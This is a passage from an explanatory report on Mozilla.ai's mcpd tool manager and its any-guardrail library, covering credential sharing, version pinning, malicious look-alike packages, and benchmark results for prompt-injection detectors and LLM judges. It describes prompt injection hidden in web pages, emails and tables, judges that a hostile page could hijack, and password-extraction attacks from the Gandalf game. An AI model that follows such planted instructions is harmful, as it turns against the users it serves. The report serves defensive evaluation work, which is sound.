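Many servers need a password or token, which programmers shouldn't store in a shared file, so `.mcpd.toml` lists only the names of the secrets a server needs. The values are in a separate folder on the programmer's own computer. For other machines, `mcpd config export` produces a file with placeholders such as `${MCPD__SLACK_MCP__SLACK_BOT_TOKEN}`, and the system that runs mcpd supplies the real values.

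A few weeks after mcpd's launch post, Mozilla.ai released mcpd-proxy for code editors with built-in agents, such as VS Code and Cursor. According to the announcement, *mcpd-proxy*, the company had already discussed the idea internally, but acted on it because a data scientist in Microsoft's AI consulting practice asked for one URL that would give a whole team its tools. A company can run one mcpd for everyone, and each developer adds one entry to their editor's settings. In the demonstration, an agent in the editor finds code changes that have waited more than five hours for review and posts the list to Slack.

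This saves each developer from setting up every server, but it also means sharing credentials. The sample configuration has one GitHub token and one Slack token for the whole team. Every developer's agent would appear on GitHub under the same account, and anyone who broke into the central mcpd could take both tokens.

### Which launch plans have shipped

At the launch, Mozilla.ai planned to let mcpd monitor requests, apply policies and limits to them, and guard against prompt injection, the hidden instructions that a web page may contain. It later released a plugin system for these tasks. Plugins are separate programs that mcpd runs on each request or reply, in seven categories that include authentication, rate limits and audit logs. Only plugins in the "content" category may alter requests or replies. Such a plugin could remove suspicious instructions from the museum's page before the model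 reads it, but someone has to write the plugin first. Mozilla.ai provides SDKs for Go, Python and .NET, and *mcpd Plugins* has sample code for simpler jobs, such as checking a token.

*Plugin Configuration* explains that mcpd logs a plugin's failure and lets the request through unless the programmer has marked the plugin as `required`. Mozilla.ai's own example leaves the rate limiter unmarked, so if it crashed, a runaway agent could make unlimited calls. The documentation is also inconsistent about when monitoring happens. Its table puts monitoring first, but its worked example puts it after the content plugins, in which case the logs would contain the altered request instead of the original.

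mcpd has part of its planned support for containers, which are sealed packages that hold a program with everything it needs. It can run inside Docker, the best-known container system, and can start tool servers that come as Docker images. In the launch post, Mozilla.ai also promised an operator for Kubernetes, the standard system for managing containers across many machines. *Mozilla.ai Docs*, the index of the company's documentation, had no page for one in late November 2026.

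### What pinning protects against

With pinning, the web reader gets the same release of the fetch server on every machine until someone edits the file. If the server's maker renames a tool in the next version, the agent keeps working. If attackers publish a malicious new version, as happened to LiteLLM, mcpd won't pick it up automatically.

Pinning only keeps the server at the version named in the file, even if that version is malicious or has a security hole. The fetch server also relies on other packages, and a fresh installation can bring in newer versions of those unless the server's maker has pinned them too. The list of permitted tools restricts what agents can ask for, but it doesn't make a bad server safe, because the server's own code runs with whatever access the computer gives it.

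Users also have to pin versions themselves. In the mcpd-proxy announcement, Mozilla.ai recommends pinned versions, but its sample file sets the GitHub server to `@latest`, and the editor settings in the same post start mcpd-proxy without specifying a version.

mcpd can check a plugin's version against its commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of its source. If the programmer has recorded the expected hash, mcpd requests the hash from the plugin at startup and rejects the plugin if the two don't match. This will catch an accidental mix-up, but an attacker who replaced the plugin could have the replacement report the expected hash. The check is therefore weaker than Mozilla.ai's description, which says it "ensures you're running exactly the code you expect".

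Attackers have already used mcpd's name. The README of its desktop app, *mcpd Client*, opens with a warning about three packages on npm, the public index for JavaScript code. Mozilla.ai confirmed that `mcpd-bridge-server` was malicious and told users to treat `mcpd-http-gateway` and `@mcpd/setup` as malicious too. Pinning a version would not have protected a programmer who installed one of these packages. Mozilla.ai publishes only under names that begin with `@mozilla-ai/`.

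### Use and maintenance in 2026

any-agent had about 1,200 stars on GitHub on 22 May 2026, according to beam's *mozilla-ai/any-agent*, a profile on a site that tracks AI projects. Eighteen people had contributed code, and the last change was 13 days old. That is a respectable following for a library of its kind, though smaller than any-llm's. tinyagent is much younger. Its listing on the Python package index, *tinyagent*, shows version 0.1.1, and a version number is no guide to how many people use it.

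There is even less evidence about mcpd. Mozilla.ai published version 0.3.0 on 28 January 2026 and has released at least one version since. The Go package index lists no other projects that import it (*mcpd*, 2026), but this is weak evidence of low use, because people run mcpd as a program and have no reason to import it. The best sign of outside interest is the request from Microsoft, a single conversation that Mozilla.ai itself reported.

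mcpd was still on the stack page in late October, and in late November the company's documentation covered mcpd, tinyagent and any-agent alike. Of the three, only any-agent has a published notice that its development is over.

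## What does any-guardrail do, and what have tests with it found?

mcpd controls which tools the web reader can use, but not what the fetched pages contain. any-guardrail can check that text. The programmer can run it in a callback, so that it examines each page before the model does:

```python
from any_guardrail import AnyGuardrail, GuardrailName

guardrail = AnyGuardrail.create(GuardrailName.DEEPSET)
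result = guardrail.validate(page_text)
if not result.valid:
    page_text = "A safety filter blocked this page."
```

`DEEPSET` selects a small prompt injection detector made by the company deepset. Changing the name to `SUSFACTOR` selects a different company's detector, and the rest of the code stays the same.

### Classifiers and judges

The deepset detector is a classifier, so it can only sort text into labels its makers chose in advance, here "legitimate" and "injection". The model produces one number per label, and a formula called softmax turns the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the numbers are 2 for injection and 0 for legitimate, the probability of injection is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88%, and the verdict is "injection".

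Classifiers that do the same job use different labels, and these small differences break programs. deepset's classifier labels risky input `INJECTION`, while PIGuard, a detector from university researchers, uses `injection`. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has only `LABEL_0` and `LABEL_1`, and the programmer has to know that `LABEL_1` means an attack. any-guardrail has the meaning of each model's labels built in.

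GLIDER, from Patronus AI, is a judge. According to *Glider*, the programmer must supply a description of what to check, a scoring rubric and a pass mark. GLIDER's reply contains its reasoning, the phrases that influenced it and a whole-number score. any-guardrail picks out the score and compares it with the pass mark. This also requires specifying whether a high score is good or bad, since rubrics can do either. Replacing deepset's detector with GLIDER therefore means writing a rubric as well as changing the name.

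Classifiers are fast, and judges are flexible enough to apply a policy the programmer has just written. But a judge is also a language model reading hostile text, so a page that can hijack the web reader might hijack its judge too. A classifier can't follow a page's instructions, though clever wording can still fool it.

### One format, many meanings

Every guardrail in the library returns a `GuardrailOutput`. *Types* defines its fields, of which four matter most:

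- `valid` is true if the text passed.
- `score` is a risk score, where higher means riskier.
- `explanation` holds the reasons, if the guardrail gives any.
- `categories` lists the kinds of harm checked, such as violent crime, and which of them the guardrail found.

The format lets the code above run with any guardrail, but `score` varies in meaning and is sometimes empty. PIGuard's score is the model's probability that the text is an injection. GLIDER's is a position on the programmer's own rubric, converted to a risk, and it stays empty unless the programmer also supplies the ends of the scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard always leaves `score` empty, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, because the model only answers "violation" or "safe". A rule such as "block everything above 0.8" would crash on an empty score, and it would mean something different for each guardrail that supplies one.

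Even two probabilities may not be comparable. SusFactor, the detector that replaced deepset's above, splits a long text into overlapping chunks of 510 tokens and reports the highest chunk score, as *SusFactor* explains. A page of 5,000 tokens makes 11 chunks, so if each harmless chunk had an independent 2% chance of setting off the detector, the page would have a 20% chance. SusFactor's maker, 0DIN, tells customers in *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic* to score their own labelled prompts, and users of other guardrails need to do the same.

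`valid` is similarly limited, since it means only that the guardrail recognised nothing in the text as bad. PIGuard checks only for injections, so it can pass a page of violent threats. *WildGuard* describes a guardrail that checks for harmful requests and replies instead.

### Ten detectors on emails and tables

Mozilla.ai used the library in 2025 to test whether existing open-source guardrails could protect agents. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports how ten prompt-injection detectors performed on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material an agent might read. One test used 11,250 attacks in emails, and the other used 22,550 in tables. BIPIA has no harmless examples, so Mozilla.ai added the same 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, to both tests.

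Recall is the share of attacks a detector catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

On emails, PIGuard had a recall of 0.96, a precision of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.86. These figures also give the number of false alarms:

```text
attacks caught:           0.96 × 11,250   = 10,800
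alarms in total:          10,800 / 0.79   ≈ 13,670
false alarms:             13,670 − 10,800 ≈  2,870
share of harmless prompts: 2,870 / 11,248 ≈    26%
```

So PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for other detectors. The bottom row is a hypothetical detector that flags everything.

| Detector | F1, emails | Recall, emails | F1, tables | Recall, tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
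|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 6% |
| deepset | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.0 | about 56% |
| Pangolin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.77 | about 32% |
| Harm Guard | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.09 | about 1% |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 100% |

PIGuard's F1 was higher on tables because that test had twice as many attacks, so a larger share of its alarms were real. The higher score doesn't show that it handled tables better, since its recall fell slightly and it flagged the same harmless prompts. The larger number of attacks also raises the F1 in the bottom row. In both tests, Pangolin's F1 was no better than the score from flagging everything.

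Sentinel had the best F1 on emails but missed 98% of the attacks in tables. A team that tested guardrails only on emails would reasonably have chosen Sentinel and had almost no protection against attacks in spreadsheets. This is a strong argument for a library that makes it easy for teams to test several guardrails on their own data.

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was a strong guardrail that also let harmless prompts through, but the claim about harmless prompts is generous. If one web page in a thousand contained an attack, a detector with PIGuard's detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 2,600 of 10,000 pages, and about ten of those would contain attacks.

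But the test doesn't show whether PIGuard would flag a quarter of ordinary web pages, because the harmless examples were prompts written for a chatbot, not web pages, emails or tables. The attacks and the harmless texts therefore differed in format as well as intent, and a detector could have scored better just by reacting to the format. A better test would use the same emails with and without the attack. Mozilla.ai also left out BIPIA's question-answering and summarisation texts, which are closer to what the web reader sees, because they were harder to generate.

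### Later results for the detectors

Mozilla.ai has since added measurements on other datasets to its documentation pages *PIGuard*, *Prompt Guard 2*, *GLiGuard*, *Deepset* and *Jasper*. The most useful dataset is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The PIGuard team built it to measure how often detectors flag harmless text by mistake. Miller reports in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* that the team's study found existing detectors did barely better than guessing. The Gandalf dataset consists of attacks from a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password.

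| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Gandalf attacks caught | F1 on deepset's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 8%* | 96% | 0.80 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3% | 97% | 0.24 |
| GLiGuard | 12% | 62% | 0.50 |
| deepset | 71% | 88% | 0.99* |
| Jasper | 84% | 92% | 0.98* |

The asterisks mark results labeled as contaminated in the documentation, meaning the detector may have had an unfair advantage. For example, deepset's detector was trained on the dataset on which it scores 0.99. It flags most of the harmless prompts in NotInject, so the 0.99 is a poor reason to choose it.

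Prompt Guard 2, which was not in the 2025 test, looks like PIGuard's strongest rival. It has the fewest false alarms and the best result on Gandalf, but a very low F1 on deepset's data. Its lead over PIGuard on NotInject is small. All five rates are multiples of 1/95, so the test probably used 95 of the 339 prompts, and the difference between 3% and 8% would be five prompts. Prompt Guard 2 has no BIPIA result, so PIGuard still has the best evidence for detecting attacks hidden in documents.

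Mozilla.ai has become stricter about such comparisons. Under the rules in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share the same version of the dataset, labels, metric, threshold policy and test software. The software that prints the results enforces this rule.

### Judging tool calls

The second part of the 2025 test covered the agent's own actions, which can go wrong if, for example, the web reader calls "fetch" without an address or calls a tool that doesn't exist. Mozilla.ai gave GLIDER and another judge, FlowJudge, 13,054 examples from HammerBench, a benchmark of tool calls. Each example included a conversation, a list of tools and the agent's call. The judges evaluated whether the call had enough parameters, was relevant to the request and used a tool on the list.

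GLIDER and FlowJudge both did badly. GLIDER had a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.38. FlowJudge's F1 was 0.09, and it rose to 0.5 when the prompt included three worked examples. When Mozilla.ai tried the same with GLIDER, the model judged the worked examples instead of the real call.

The post doesn't specify whether a "positive" was a correct call or a faulty one, but if the figures are ordinary precision and recall, it must have been a correct one. GLIDER then recognised only about a third of the correct calls (a recall of 0.32), and more than half of the calls it approved were faulty (a precision of 0.45). The figures would be impossible if the positives were faulty calls. At least three quarters of the calls, about 9,800, were faulty, so GLIDER would have caught about 3,100 of them. A precision of 0.45 would then require about 3,800 correct calls wrongly flagged as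 faulty, but there were at most about 3,260 correct calls in total.

FlowJudge's figures are harder to interpret because its precision of about 0.61 and recall of 0.52 with examples should give an F1 of 0.56, not the reported 0.5. The figures may be averages over both classes, in which case GLIDER's might be too. The conclusion that neither judge was usable doesn't depend on this, but the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

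FlowJudge also gave inconsistent verdicts. Mozilla.ai ran it three times on the same data and measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a judge that passes half of all calls, this means that two runs agree 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one example, a user asked about a speeding record in Nanjing and the agent made a correct call, which FlowJudge scored 1, 2 and 1 out of 2. According to its first explanation, the call met every criterion, but FlowJudge still deducted a point for missing details.

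Both judges are fine-tuned versions of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and neither was designed for this task. Their failure is weak evidence about how a judge built on one of today's large models would perform. Also, probably only part of the task needs a judge. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a tool is on the list and whether the call has all its required parameters, which leaves only relevance to be judged.

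Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran a range of newer guardrails on 7,232 prompts in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of them. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* concludes that no guardrail is best for every purpose, since some catch more harm and others block harmless text less often. The test covered only users' prompts, and Artificial Analysis said future benchmarks should include tool calls. Mozilla.ai's catalogue, *Guardrails*, now includes IBM's Granite Guardian, a judge meant to cover tool calls, but Mozilla.ai has not published a repeat of the HammerBench test with it.

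### The same policy in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai's next test, in February 2026, was about advice to asylum seekers. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* combined any-guardrail, which Daniel Nissani developed, with scenarios and policies by Roya Pakzad, a former senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation. General safety filters are a poor fit for this subject because advice that sounds harmless, such as contacting one's embassy, can be dangerous for someone fleeing that country's government.

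The test had 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small each answered all 60, producing 180 answers. Three judges then checked each answer twice, once against a policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi. The judges were FlowJudge, GLIDER and GPT-5-nano, a small general model that any-guardrail turns into a judge with a short instruction. A reliable judge would give each answer the same result both times.

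GLIDER, which scored answers from 0 to 4, often gave the same answer two different scores. The scores differed by at least two points, half the scale, for 36% of Gemini's answers, 40% of GPT-4o's and 53% of Mistral's. FlowJudge's two scores differed by that much in 0% to 3.3% of cases. GPT-5-nano gave only a pass or fail, and it changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases.

FlowJudge's stability is less impressive given that its average scores lay between 4.2 and 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was passing nearly everything, so its scores could vary little. A Farsi-speaking researcher who also scored the answers found all three models worse in Farsi than in English. FlowJudge missed this problem, which the test was meant to detect, and under the English policy it rated GPT-4o and Mistral higher in Farsi.

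GLIDER's result also needs some caution because the team only had enough time and memory to run GLIDER and FlowJudge once. Part of the difference may be random variation, like FlowJudge's on tool calls. Running GLIDER twice with the English policy would have shown how much. Only one person scored the responses, so we don't know how far a second expert would have agreed.

The judges' explanations are more worrying than their scores. GLIDER criticised an answer for misusing names that weren't in it, and once assumed that a user was Syrian when the question didn't mention nationality. Asked how long a rejected applicant in Milan has to appeal, the models gave answers of around 15 and 30 days, which varied between languages. FlowJudge called the advice "clear, actionable, and factual", though it couldn't look up the law.

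### Judges that can search

A judge that can't check facts might do better if it can search the web. Pakzad's team tried this in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and described the session in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026). Thirty-five participants chose scenarios and policies, then compared judges with and without tools on the same answers. The two kinds of judge agreed 90% of the time.

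The 90% agreement doesn't show that searching is pointless, because GPT-5-nano made only 0.2 tool calls per run on average, so its searching version usually worked just like the ordinary judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched every time and made 4.1 calls on average, but the report doesn't break down the 90% by model. The figure also doesn't measure correctness. In one case, searching revealed a factual error that the ordinary judge had missed, and the verdict fell from a pass to borderline. A few such cases could matter more to an asylum seeker than all the cases where the verdicts agreed.

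### Integrations and users

The library launched with open-source models, but its catalogue now has 40 entries, including paid services that run on their makers' servers. One of these services is from Alinia AI, whose models Mozilla.ai recommends for their handling of language and culture, which was the guardrails' weak point in the asylum study.

SusFactor has closer ties to Mozilla. 0DIN trained the detector using submissions to its bug bounty, which pays researchers for new attacks on AI models. 0DIN's website labels the product "by Mozilla", and *SusFactor*, the technical paper by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, lists Mozilla email addresses for its developers. The model is proprietary. Customers can run it themselves under a paid licence or use a trial version on 0DIN's servers, but 0DIN's *any-guardrail Integration* warns against sending sensitive data to the trial version. any-guardrail's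 documentation doesn't yet have benchmark results for comparing SusFactor with PIGuard.

There is hardly any evidence of how many people use the library. The package tracker depscope's *any-guardrail* page shows 19 downloads a week, which is very few even for a specialist tool. But the page is undated and covers version 0.3.2, while the newer benchmark results come from version 0.7.4, so the figure may be well out of date.
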